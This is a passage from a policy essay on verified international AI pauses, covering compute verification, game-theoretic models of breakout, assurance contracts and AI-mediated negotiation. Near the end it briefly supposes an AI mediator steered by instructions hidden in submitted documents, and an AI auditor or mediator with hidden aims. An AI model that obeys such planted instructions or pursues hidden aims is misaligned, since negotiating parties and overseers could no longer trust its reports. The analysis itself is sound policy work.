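Davidson doubts that a government would carry out this threat. Suppose the United States cheats. China can destroy the American data centers and expect to lose its own in return, or it can race and keep them. Nuclear deterrence works when fear of retaliation stops a country from attacking, but here the same fear would stop China from punishing the cheater. China would also lose more, because the destruction would reduce its compute from about half of America's to about a tenth. To keep each other from rebuilding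 quickly, both sides would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then could make up most of the physical economy.

As one fix, Davidson suggests having reliable AI systems bomb the data centers without human approval. That would remove the hesitation, but no human would be in a position to recognize a false alarm, as Stanislav Petrov did in 1983.

The alternative is to freeze the number of chips and let software improve slowly. Davidson leans toward starting this way, partly because adding data centers later is easier than persuading countries to destroy them. But better software can leak to secret projects, while data centers can't. More compute may also be a safer way to make AI more capable, since developers could keep using models whose reasoning people can read. Davidson is still sympathetic to Plan A and thinks both options have serious risks.

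### What delay costs people alive today

The objection that delay leads to deaths applies even more to a pause of years than to one of six weeks. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. In the paper's simplest model, launching superintelligence raises the life expectancy of people alive today even if the chance of catastrophe is as high as 97%. This holds, for example, for someone who would live another 40 years without superintelligence and another 1,400 years with it if all went well.

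This compares launching with never launching, but a decision about a pause depends on how quickly waiting lowers the risk. About 0.7% of the world's people die each year. If the chance of catastrophe is 20%, a one-year wait improves the average living person's chance of surviving to see a safe launch when it lowers the risk by more than about 0.6 percentage points. Someone could therefore support the first years of a pause, when researchers are learning quickly, but oppose the last years, when the risk is falling too slowly.

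Under many assumptions, the best strategy in Bostrom's models is to move quickly to AGI (AI about as capable as people across the board) and then pause briefly before full deployment, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026). Plan A's pause also comes late, but it lasts five years. At today's death rate, about 300 million people would die in that time. The number could be much lower if AI at the level of top experts cured diseases during the pause, as it does in the scenario.

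In the introduction to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says the paper deliberately leaves out the aim of reducing existential risk for its own sake, which would give weight to future generations. In a reply to critics, he adds that he would not argue that considering only existing people is the correct moral view. Anyone who cares about future generations has reason to accept a longer delay, since extinction would prevent those generations from ever existing. But a long delay also leaves more time for a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic that safe superintelligence might have prevented.

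### How each side could check on the other

A pause also depends on whether each country can tell that the other is keeping it. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a Safe AI Forum report from November, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) describe three complementary kinds of verification: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based. The first seems to cover inspections and whistleblowers, the second computational evidence of what a data center did, and the third equipment built into chips and networks. They write that the mechanisms "vary in maturity" and that practical arrangements will need more research and testing.

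Shih and colleagues also ask how to turn broad goals into claims that somebody can check. An inspector can't confirm that a country is "developing AI responsibly", but might be able to confirm that no training run at a given site exceeded a set amount of compute. These are the main options:

| Check | What it can detect | What it misses | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations of compute | Conflicts with sales and customs records | Chips a government hides or can't find | Usable now |
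| Chip counts and cameras | Chips missing from declared sites | Secret sites, and what the chips are doing | Usable now, if inspectors get access |
| Data-center audits | Forbidden training at declared sites | Work that bypasses the recording equipment | Designs exist, but they need testing |
| Hardware mechanisms | Chips that move or run without permission | Older chips, and chips that someone has altered | Mostly needs new hardware |
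| Intelligence | Large buildings, heavy power use, odd purchases | Small or well-disguised projects | In use now for other purposes |
| Whistleblowers | Deliberate deception | Projects with loyal or frightened staff | Usable now, but unpredictable |

All but the last focus mainly on compute. The United Nations' *Verification of frontier AI* (2025) explains that developers can't do without it. Large data centers are also hard to hide, and Kokotajlo estimates that about 99% of the compute useful for AI progress is in ones that governments could declare.

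Declarations work only if governments know where their own chips are, and Kokotajlo warns that smuggling could prevent this. China might sincerely want a deal but be unable to account for smuggled chips, and the United States couldn't tell this from cheating. Kokotajlo would therefore either enforce export controls properly or repeal them.

Inspectors could begin counting chips immediately, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). They would visit data centers and install cameras to make sure declared chips stay there. But like nuclear inspectors in Iraq before 1991, they would learn little about sites they didn't visit. A commenter on *An international AI slowdown is ready whenever politicians* expects security agencies to resist opening classified sites.

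The AI Futures Project thinks a hidden 1.5% of the world's chips would need more than ten years to produce a decisive advantage. If legal compute grew a hundredfold while the hidden stock stayed the same, the hidden share would fall to about 0.015%. This is an argument for allowing the growth in compute that worries Davidson.

Counting chips does not show what they are computing, so somebody has to check the computations. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a design in which devices record a data center's network traffic. Evaluators then repeat some of the computations on isolated machines to see whether the results match, so neither country has to trust the other's chips.

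Evaluators need to repeat only a small share of the recorded tasks if the operator can't predict which ones they will choose. If they repeat 1%, they have a 99% chance of repeating at least one task from a forbidden training run that involves 500 tasks, and a 39% chance if it involves 50. Work that never appears in the records can't be sampled, so protecting the recording devices matters more than repeating a larger share. In a discussion of *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute*, one participant suggests checking first how operators use finished models, and auditing new models afterward until people can verify training directly.

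Hardware mechanisms could report a chip's location or stop it from running without permission. They could respond faster than inspectors, but a government may fear that its rival has built in a secret way to switch off the government's chips. Millions of existing chips also lack these mechanisms.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) describes three groups of methods, one of which, intelligence gathering, doesn't need the other side's consent. Satellites might detect a new data center, but they can't show what it is for. An insider can explain its purpose, as Ken Alibek explained the Soviet germ weapons program. If each of 200 people on a secret project had an independent 2% chance per year of reporting it, the chance that at least one would do so within a year would be about 98%. If fear of punishment cut each person's chance to 0.1%, the chance of at least one report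 would fall to about 18%.

Several imperfect checks together can be fairly strong. If chip counts, intelligence and whistleblowers would each miss a secret project half the time, all three would miss it only one time in eight. That assumes the checks fail independently, but a government good at hiding a project from spies is probably also good at keeping its staff quiet.

None of this would help much if researchers found a way to build superintelligence with little compute. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement thinks this is likely and wants to restrict the publication of AI research. The group replied that Plan A does slow work on new algorithms, and that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge the risks.

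*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, is fairly optimistic that countries could verify many agreements without speculative technology, though some would need large investments. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the equipment for Plan A is one to two years away. Kokotajlo expects the first hardware to cost less than $10 billion and to add at most about 1% to the cost of each new data center. If AI begins to replace researchers in 2027, an agreement would have to start with chip counts and inspections and add the remaining verification measures later. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* lists slow progress on verification among the plan's possible failures.

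### Why the time to respond shrinks

A check helps only if it reveals a breakout while the other country can still respond. Gan calculates how long such a response remains possible during a pause that begins at *F* = 0, with the follower six months behind.

In Gan's example, each country gets 2.5 from a mutual pause and 1.0 from a race. A country that breaks the pause gets 3.2 if its rival doesn't respond, but only 1.0 if the rival discovers the violation in time and restarts. If the probability of timely discovery is *P*, the expected payoff from cheating is 3.2(1 − *P*) + 1.0*P*. This is no better than the 2.5 from complying once *P* reaches 32%.

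Let *m* be the average number of discoveries per month that monitoring would produce, and *w* the length of the window in months. The chance of timely discovery is then 1 − exp(−*mw*), so *mw* must be at least 0.383. But monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27*m*, and pausing instead of racing raises it by only 1.5, so neither will accept an *m* above 1.5/27, or about 0.0556. The window must therefore last at least 0.383/0.0556, or about 6.9 months.

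At the start of the pause, a follower that broke out would need 12 months to catch up. But Gan assumes that compute keeps doubling every six months, so a secret project that starts later has more of it. The visible gap between the countries stays the same while the time to respond shrinks:

| Month of the pause | Time to catch up | Value of pausing, after monitoring costs | Better than a race (1.0)? |
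|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 months | 1.64 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 months | 1.49 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 months | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 months | 1.04 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 months | 0.70 | No |

Cooperation stops being worthwhile at month 18.9. The date is sensitive to the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation is worthwhile |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
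| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |

Shared safety research makes the pause safer and therefore more valuable, so the countries will pay for more monitoring and have less to gain by cheating. At half the monitoring cost, the agreement does not fail at month 31.8, because after that a cheater would no longer have time to catch up before Gan's pause is due to end at month 36.

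Gan's inputs are illustrative and not estimated from evidence. The payoffs also assume that even a temporary lead is decisive. If instead only the first country to reach the top level wins, no breakout by the follower succeeds in the example, because the leader restarts on schedule and still gets there first.

It also takes less monitoring to deter a rational country from cheating than to stop a determined one. With a 32% chance of timely discovery, a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. To cut its chance of success to 10% at the start of the pause, the countries would need about three and a half times as much monitoring as either would pay for. Gan counts only the money and effort that monitoring takes, not the risk of revealing secrets to a rival, which Coe and Vaynman consider the main obstacle to arms control.

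The threat to restart can be less believable when racing is very dangerous. If governments accepted the scenario's estimate that racing has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe, a leader that caught its rival cheating would at first prefer to keep waiting rather than race. The threat becomes believable only after 6.1 months of safety research, and at the usual monitoring cost, cooperation then lasts only until month 10.4.

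### Could a pause last 60 months?

Plan A's pause would last 60 months. The pause in Gan's basic example lasts less than a third as long. With shared safety research it lasts about two fifths as long, and with cheaper monitoring a little more than half. But Plan A's pause differs from Gan's in several ways.

Plan A would let China nearly catch up before 2035, and Gan finds that more equal rivals have less time to respond. If the follower had as much compute as the leader and were still six months behind, it would need only 4.4 months to catch up at the start of the pause. No agreement would then hold at the usual monitoring cost. If the two countries were equal in capability as well, a secret project would take the lead immediately, so the time to respond would depend on how large a lead would be decisive.

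On the other hand, compute grows more slowly in Plan A than in Gan's example. Davidson quotes the plan as expecting an increase of 0.1 to 0.3 orders of magnitude a year from 2034 to 2040, which means that compute doubles every one to three years. Gan has a formula for two equal countries. If a breakout is decisive only when it gains as much as the first year of full-speed development would, and the other inputs stay the same, the formula gives these dates:

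| Compute doubles every | Last month in which cooperation is worthwhile |
|---|---|
| 6 months | 12 |
| 12 months | 22 |
| 18 months | 31 |
| 36 months | 60 |

So with these inputs, Plan A's pause would last its full 60 months only if compute grew at the slowest rate the plan allows for. If compute did not grow, the window would not shrink for that reason, which is another reason to consider Davidson's proposal to freeze hardware. Better algorithms could still shrink the window.

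The countries could also respond faster by agreeing beforehand on what counts as a breakout and keeping their research teams ready. In the basic example, each month's delay in restarting shortens cooperation by about four months. Inspectors could work to a stricter deadline each year as the window shrinks.

Better protection of the leader's ideas would also help. If those ideas spread half as fast, the follower would need 14.9 months rather than 12 to catch up. Plan A instead makes companies publish their research. This lets outsiders check for dangerous methods and may persuade China to join, but it gives each country less time to respond to a breakout by the other.

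### How a pause should end

A pause can be too long as well as too short. Astral Codex Ten gives three reasons to end one within a decade or two: arms control agreements tend to break down, a hidden project could eventually succeed, and improving chips could one day let a university laboratory train dangerous AI. Kokotajlo would still let the pause continue indefinitely if nobody had solved alignment by 2040.

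Finke examined eight treaties and similar agreements on weapons and the environment and found none that specifies when its purpose is complete and the whole agreement should end. Most instead have rules for a country that wants to leave early. A fixed end date is easy to verify, but AI may still be unsafe when it arrives. Companies that expect the limits to end on that date will also prepare to race as soon as they do.

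Finke recommends a fixed first period during which a new organization works out the conditions for resuming development. A council of experts could decide whether the risk is low enough, but a government may not accept the council's view of how much risk is worth taking. The council could instead judge narrower questions, such as whether researchers have solved a list of specific safety problems. That would be easier to agree on, though solving every problem on the list might still leave a danger nobody had thought of.

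Countries would probably also insist on a right to withdraw in extraordinary circumstances. Finke suggests four months' notice, because the fastest construction of a frontier data center so far took about that long. With a longer notice period, a country outside the agreement could build one and catch up while members were still waiting to leave. A shorter one would give the remaining members less time to prepare for a race. Four months is shorter than most notice periods in a sample of 86 international agreements.

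Plan A's final stage requires much more trust in AI. Once people are very certain that the AI is aligned, around 2040, governments would give it final control over a few critical matters, such as preventing the launch of nuclear weapons in a coup. Elected or appointed leaders would still set policy. The AI could then take longer to prepare for superintelligence, since it would keep the agreement from breaking down. Giving the AI this control makes a mistaken judgment about alignment far more dangerous than it would be if people could pause again.

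A restart could also be dangerous if countries removed all the limits at once. If compute doubled every 18 months, they would have about ten times as much after a five-year pause. The AI Futures Project estimates that what was once a year of progress could then take about ten weeks. Raising the limits in small steps, as Plan A does before 2035, would give researchers time to test each new level of capability and stop again if they found a problem.

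## AI tools and conditional pledges for reaching agreements faster

Two governments could take years to negotiate a verified pause, but some forecasters expect AI to replace human AI researchers in 2027, so coordination may have to get faster. One way to speed it up is the assurance contract, a pledge that takes effect only if others sign too. Another is to have AI systems negotiate agreements and check that each side complies.

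### Four companies and a conditional pledge

Suppose four AI companies each decide whether to slow down. Slowing down costs a company 2 in lost business and adds safety worth 1 to each of the four. If all four slow down, each gets 4 − 2 = 2, and if none does, each gets 0. But a company does better by racing whatever the others do, because it saves 2 and loses only 1 in safety. This is a four-player prisoner's dilemma, so all four race.

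Now suppose they can sign a contract that a court will enforce. The table shows what the fourth company, D, gets if the contract needs four signatures to take effect, and what it gets if three are enough:

| Other companies that sign | Four needed: D signs | Four needed: D refuses | Three needed: D signs | Three needed: D refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
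| 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 3 |

If the contract takes effect only when all four companies sign, D loses nothing by signing if another company refuses, and its signature commits all four to restraint if the others sign. D can't benefit from the others' restraint without restraining itself, because its refusal cancels the contract.

If three signatures are enough, D gets 3 by staying out while the others sign, and only 2 by joining them. Every company would like to be the one left out, so too many may refuse. If each signs with a probability of 75%, which makes signing and refusing equally good, the contract fails 26% of the time, and each company gets about 1.27 on average instead of the 2 it would get if all four signed. But the lower threshold does keep a single company from blocking the deal, since the other three can sign without it and get 1 each. Because three companies can still gain without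 the fourth, a company may refuse to sign a four-signature contract and expect the others to draw up a new one for three. A country might have reasoned the same way about the Montreal Protocol's minimum-participation clause.

A fifth developer outside the contract benefits from the others' restraint without slowing down itself. If it also takes business worth *x* from each signer, a signer gets 2 − *x*, so the four still do better than in a race as long as *x* is below 2. They could try to bring the fifth in by making its signature a condition too. It would then get 3 if it signed and all five slowed down, and 0 if it refused and all five raced. But if it expects the four to go ahead without it, it will stay out, because staying out would get it at least 4. An American court may also be unable to enforce the contract against a developer in China. The four could limit their losses by agreeing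 that the contract lapses once an outsider's models come within a set distance of their own in capability.

All this assumes that competition law permits the contract and that someone can check compliance. A court could enforce a cap on training compute more easily than a promise to "slow down".

### A bonus for signing

Even the four-signature contract can fail if D expects another company to refuse. D would then believe that its own signature makes no difference, so a small drawback, such as legal fees or nervous investors, would be enough to deter it from signing.

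The economist Alexander Tabarrok (not Maxwell Tabarrok, who replied to Bostrom) proposed a remedy for this kind of problem in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts* (1998). In a dominant assurance contract, the organizer pays a bonus to everyone who signed if too few people sign. Kling, in *High Fixed Costs and Public Goods*, quotes an example in which a project costs $800 and is worth $100 to each of ten people. Say the organizer asks each of them for $80 and promises a refund plus $5 if anyone refuses. Someone who contributes gains $20 if the other nine do too, and $5 if any of them refuses. Someone who refuses gets nothing either way, so contributing is better whatever the others do.

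In theory everyone contributes and the organizer never pays a bonus, but in practice organizers pay about 33% of the time, according to Foresight Institute's *Dominant Assurance Contracts*, a summary of a talk. Even so, in laboratory experiments, bonuses designed to attract early contributors nearly doubled the success rate of crowdfunding campaigns at very low cost, according to an abstract in *Alex Tabarrok's Forthcoming or Published Papers*.

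A bonus can also reveal what the person offering it expects. *Improving Behavioral Alignment in LLM Social Simulations via Context Formation and Navigation* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which only the inventors knew whether their inventions were good. Promising investors a bonus if an invention missed its funding target was more expensive for inventors with bad inventions, because those were more likely to miss it. Good inventions won funding more often when inventors chose whether to offer the bonus than when the experimenters assigned it at random. An AI company that offered to pay its rivals if a joint pledge failed might persuade them that it meant to sign.

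For the four AI companies, a foundation or government could fund the bonus. The bonus would need to exceed whatever a company loses by signing a pledge that then fails, which could be far more than the few dollars at stake in the experiments. The sponsor would lose money if one company was certain to refuse. Nobody has tested such a contract on AI companies.

### Signing in secret

A company might accept a joint slowdown but not want investors to know this unless the others accept too. Employees who favor a slowdown may fear retaliation. Cashman (2026), in *Safe Collective Expression with Social Assurance Contracts*, proposes that an administrator keep signatures secret, publish them together once there are enough, and destroy them otherwise.

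In Cashman's example, one employee has signed a public letter. Four others agree with it, but each will sign only if their signature brings the total to a certain minimum, which is two names for the first person, three for the second, and five for each of the last two. The first two sign, which makes three names. Neither of the last two will sign next, because that would make only four. A secret contract collects both their signatures and publishes them together, so the letter goes from three names to five without exposing either person before it has five. Someone who needs six names can then sign in public.

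The danger is that signers' names could leak, because their anonymity can't be restored the way a failed crowdfunding campaign can refund its backers. Secrecy also protects only those who sign, and it doesn't persuade anyone who wants to race.

### Forethought's proposals

*AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), by the research organization Forethought, suggests that automated negotiation could help labs and nations find and commit to alternatives to racing. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* describes how several AI coordination tools might work.

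In automated negotiation, each party has an AI delegate that reads its documents and asks about its priorities. The delegates then talk through a neutral AI mediator, which searches for deals that everyone would like. Each delegate returns to its party with a proposal and an explanation of what it would take to get more. This would save time and cover far more possible deals than human negotiators can consider. Each party has to trust its delegate to pursue the party's real interests and not just say what the party wants to hear. Forethought calls this an unsolved problem.

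Rivals could also give the mediator information they wouldn't share with each other. *LLMs as trusted mediators* applies this idea to AI labs, which don't want to reveal how advanced their models are or the worst terms they would accept. Each lab would send an encrypted message to a mediator running on sealed hardware that even its operator can't inspect. The hardware would also produce cryptographic proof that it was running the agreed program.

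For example, four companies might tell the mediator that they would accept a joint delay of at most 90, 60, 45 and 30 days. The mediator would announce 30 days, and nobody would learn which companies would have accepted a longer delay. But if two companies used the mediator repeatedly, one could change its own answer each time and see whether a deal still appeared. Seven attempts would be enough to find the other's limit to within a day, so the rules would have to restrict the number of attempts.

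Companies could also lie to the mediator. If the company with a limit of 30 days would prefer 10, it does better by claiming its limit is 10. A better mediator can't fully solve this. In 1983 the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that when a buyer and seller each have private information about what the goods are worth to them, and nobody subsidizes the deal, no voluntary procedure can in general make them complete every worthwhile trade. If each side's value is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, the best possible procedure misses 44% of the worthwhile trades. These are the least valuable ones, so it still achieves 84% of the possible gains.

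Once rivals have a deal, confidential monitoring could help them keep it. They would agree on an AI auditor and the questions it should answer, such as whether a company had exceeded its compute limit. The auditor would examine the company's internal data and ask for anything that seemed missing. It would then give both sides its conclusions, say whether it had seen enough to judge, and delete the data. Inspections would then be less likely to expose secrets, the problem that Coe and Vaynman describe in arms control.

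Rivals would have to believe that the auditor can't leak or keep what it sees, and that the company hasn't shown it convincing fake records. Forethought thinks the most useful versions are technically difficult. An auditor that sees only digital records may also need human inspectors to check that the records match what is in the building.

Structured transparency would help the public, rather than a rival, check an institution's claims. The institution would routinely put its records in a secure system, where AI would compare them with its public statements and flag contradictions for human investigators. A regulator could use this to check a company's safety claims without publishing its secrets. Forethought believes the basic comparison is possible today, but a company that falsifies its records would be much harder to catch. The system could also flag true statements by mistake, and an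 error rate of one in a thousand would produce 100 false alarms for every 100,000 statements checked.

### What mediation experiments have found

The best-known test of AI mediation is Google DeepMind's "Habermas Machine", published in 2024. The researchers ran it with 5,734 UK residents in April and May 2023, according to *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026). Participants wrote their opinions on a public question. One language model drafted statements for the group, and a second predicted how much participants would endorse each draft. Participants then criticized a statement, and the system revised it.

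*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that more than 56% of participants preferred the AI's statements. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) adds that groups were less divided afterward, though the revised statements tended to give minority views too much weight. Volpe objects that deliberation shouldn't aim at consensus, but that matters less for rivals trying to reach a deal. For them, the study's main weakness is that participants lost nothing by agreeing.

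Hale and Gratch (2026), in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, tested AI mediators in a more hostile situation. They paid 164 people to play a seller in a dispute over a basketball jersey, with AI playing the buyer. Some had an AI mediator, some had an untrained human mediator and some had none. The AI mediator suggested trade-offs at 38% of its opportunities, compared with 7% for human mediators, and sellers' messages became less negative after it stepped in. But 47% of disputes with an AI mediator ended without a deal, compared with 58% with a human mediator and 54% with none.

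Those differences could easily be due to chance. The experiment had about 50 people in each group, but it would have needed about 340 to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap as large as the one between AI and human mediators. Professional mediators might also have done better than the untrained ones in the experiment.

### AI agents that bargain for people

In December 2025, Anthropic let AI agents buy and sell real belongings on behalf of 69 employees, each with a budget of $100. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) reports that the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 without asking the employees to approve any of them. In parallel trials, some employees were given a weaker model. For the same item, the stronger model got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, when the average price was about $20. Yet people rated the two models' deals as almost equally fair.

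Countries could face the same problem as shoppers. A government with weaker AI might accept poor terms without realizing it, or refuse to use AI negotiators for fear of doing so. Giving both sides the same model would remove the gap in skill, but both would then be exposed to that model's mistakes and biases.

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, compared ways of getting AI agents to cooperate. They had six language models play four games, including the prisoner's dilemma, and told each model to maximize its own points. In the table, 0% means that everyone acts selfishly and 100% means that everyone cooperates:

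| What the researchers added to the game | Average payoff on this scale |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7% |
| Changing partners, with a record of past behavior | 23–32% |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 59% |
| A mediator that acts for players who delegate to it | 70% |
| Contracts with payments that depend on what players do | 80% |

The agents proposed the contracts and mediators themselves and voted on them. When the researchers simulated users switching to more successful models, the last three arrangements reached 99% or more. But the software enforced every contract, and the mediators could not depart from their published plans. The results therefore support enforceable contracts but don't show how rival companies or states could get them. In every version, it also remained an equilibrium for all the agents to act selfishly.

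### Programs that read each other's code

Two programs might be able to cooperate without an enforcer if each can read the other's code. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz called this program equilibrium. Suppose both players in a prisoner's dilemma submit the same program, which cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. Both programs then cooperate. If one player submits a different program, the other player's program defects, so neither player gains by switching.

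Programs that cooperate only with exact copies of themselves are fragile, because changing one irrelevant line ends the cooperation. Later researchers designed programs that cooperate if they can prove that the other program will, but this has worked only for programs written in a special logical language. In a 2013 tournament, the top three programs ignored their opponents' code and played randomly, as Glass (2026) recounts in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*.

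Language models can now read ordinary code fairly well. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) asked models whether each of 239 programs would keep cooperating with a cooperative partner for ten rounds. The best model was right about 88% of the time, and 84% after the researchers scrambled the names in the code. If two programs each had an independent 12% chance of misreading the other, both would read correctly only about 77% of the time.

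Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had a model write programs with cooperative, selfish or deceptive aims, and simulated which would spread. Readable code makes cooperation possible but doesn't ensure it. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, cooperative and deceptive populations were both stable, while in a grid game about collecting coins, selfish programs took over.

Glass used strategies written in plain English instead of code. Nine strategies took turns deciding whether to split a sum or keep all of it, and a language model determined what each would do given the other's text. Strategies that split with cooperators and kept everything when facing exploiters did best, and the one that always kept everything came last. Losing one share because another player misjudged a strategy was about as bad for that strategy as giving five shares away. With only nine strategies, the ranking may depend on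 which ones Glass included.

A company or government could publish a strategy of this kind, such as a promise to slow down if its rivals do. But unlike a tournament program, which has to follow its code, a government can publish one policy and act on another, so its rivals would still need to monitor what it does.

### What colluders and plotters could do

A tool that helps companies agree to slow down could also help them fix prices. Forethought warns that confidential tools could help AI companies collude against the rest of society, or help a small group plan a coup. Distrust protects the public from such plots. If plotters had to approach 20 officers openly, and each had an independent 5% chance of reporting them, the chance of at least one report would be 64%. Hiding names until enough people have signed protects the employees in Cashman's example, but in a secret contract among officers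 it would also leave an informer with much less to report.

Commitment tools that let a party bind itself irrevocably can make its threats more believable as well as its promises, and Forethought fears a race to use them to extort opponents. People might also lock in an agreement before they understand its consequences.

One party could manipulate an AI mediator by hiding instructions in the documents it submits, or the company that built the mediator could favor one side. If most negotiations relied on a few similar models, a single flaw could distort many agreements at once.

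In reply, Forethought favors what it calls "defense-favoured" tools, which are versions carefully chosen to help society protect itself more than they help people who would abuse them. Its examples with little potential for misuse are open facilitation and widely available tools for analyzing institutions' rules. It also argues that somebody will build coordination tools anyway, so careful developers should influence them early. But it admits it doesn't yet know which versions are best.

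Rival AI labs most need tools for confidential negotiation and monitoring, which could reveal what a competitor is hiding. Tools for open discussion are safer but can't do this. A reasonable compromise would be to keep the companies' secrets confidential but publish every agreement they reach. A competition authority could then see that they had agreed on a training limit and not on prices. Plotters could still build a secret version of the tools for themselves.

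### When interests really conflict

A good mediator or monitor could be enough in an assurance game. In a prisoner's dilemma, AI could help detect violations, but a court or some other penalty would still have to deter them.

If one company sees little danger, it may not want the deal. Suppose D values each company's restraint at 0.25 instead of 1. If all four slowed down, the others would get 2 each, but D would get 1 − 2 = −1, so it refuses to sign. If each of the others paid D 0.5, D would get 0.5 and they would get 1.5 each, so everyone would gain. An AI negotiator could help find such a payment. But payments give worried companies a reason to pretend to be unworried, and no payments could make every company better off if three of the four are like D, because the group as a whole would lose 1 by slowing down.

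Better evidence might help more than bargaining in that case. Forethought suggests that AI forecasters with strong track records could bring rivals' expectations closer together. That would help when governments disagree about how dangerous AI is, but much less when they agree about the danger and each would accept it to avoid coming second.

### Whether the tools could arrive in time

Forethought argues that even a small speed-up could matter if it means a protective tool arrives before the danger it addresses. A group can build such a tool on its own, but it usually needs others to agree before it can delay a dangerous technology. Negotiation and facilitation tools have commercial uses, so companies will probably develop them without much encouragement. Confidential monitoring needs large investments and mostly benefits the public, so Forethought thinks it depends more on governments and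 donors. It also expects diplomats to adopt these tools more slowly than businesses.

AI tools for the highest-stakes agreements may come too late. Before two governments let an AI system examine their most secret projects, they would need strong evidence that it is loyal to neither side and has no aims of its own. Researchers can't yet provide such evidence about advanced AI, which is partly why they want a slowdown. In the meantime, human inspectors could use today's AI as an assistant and check its work.

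Lawyers could draft an assurance contract now, with a trusted person holding the signatures, if the companies found a lawful way to discuss it. Its terms, such as a fixed delay before the next large training run, would have to be simple enough for outsiders to check with existing methods. Offering the contract would also show whether the companies that say they want a joint slowdown would sign it.
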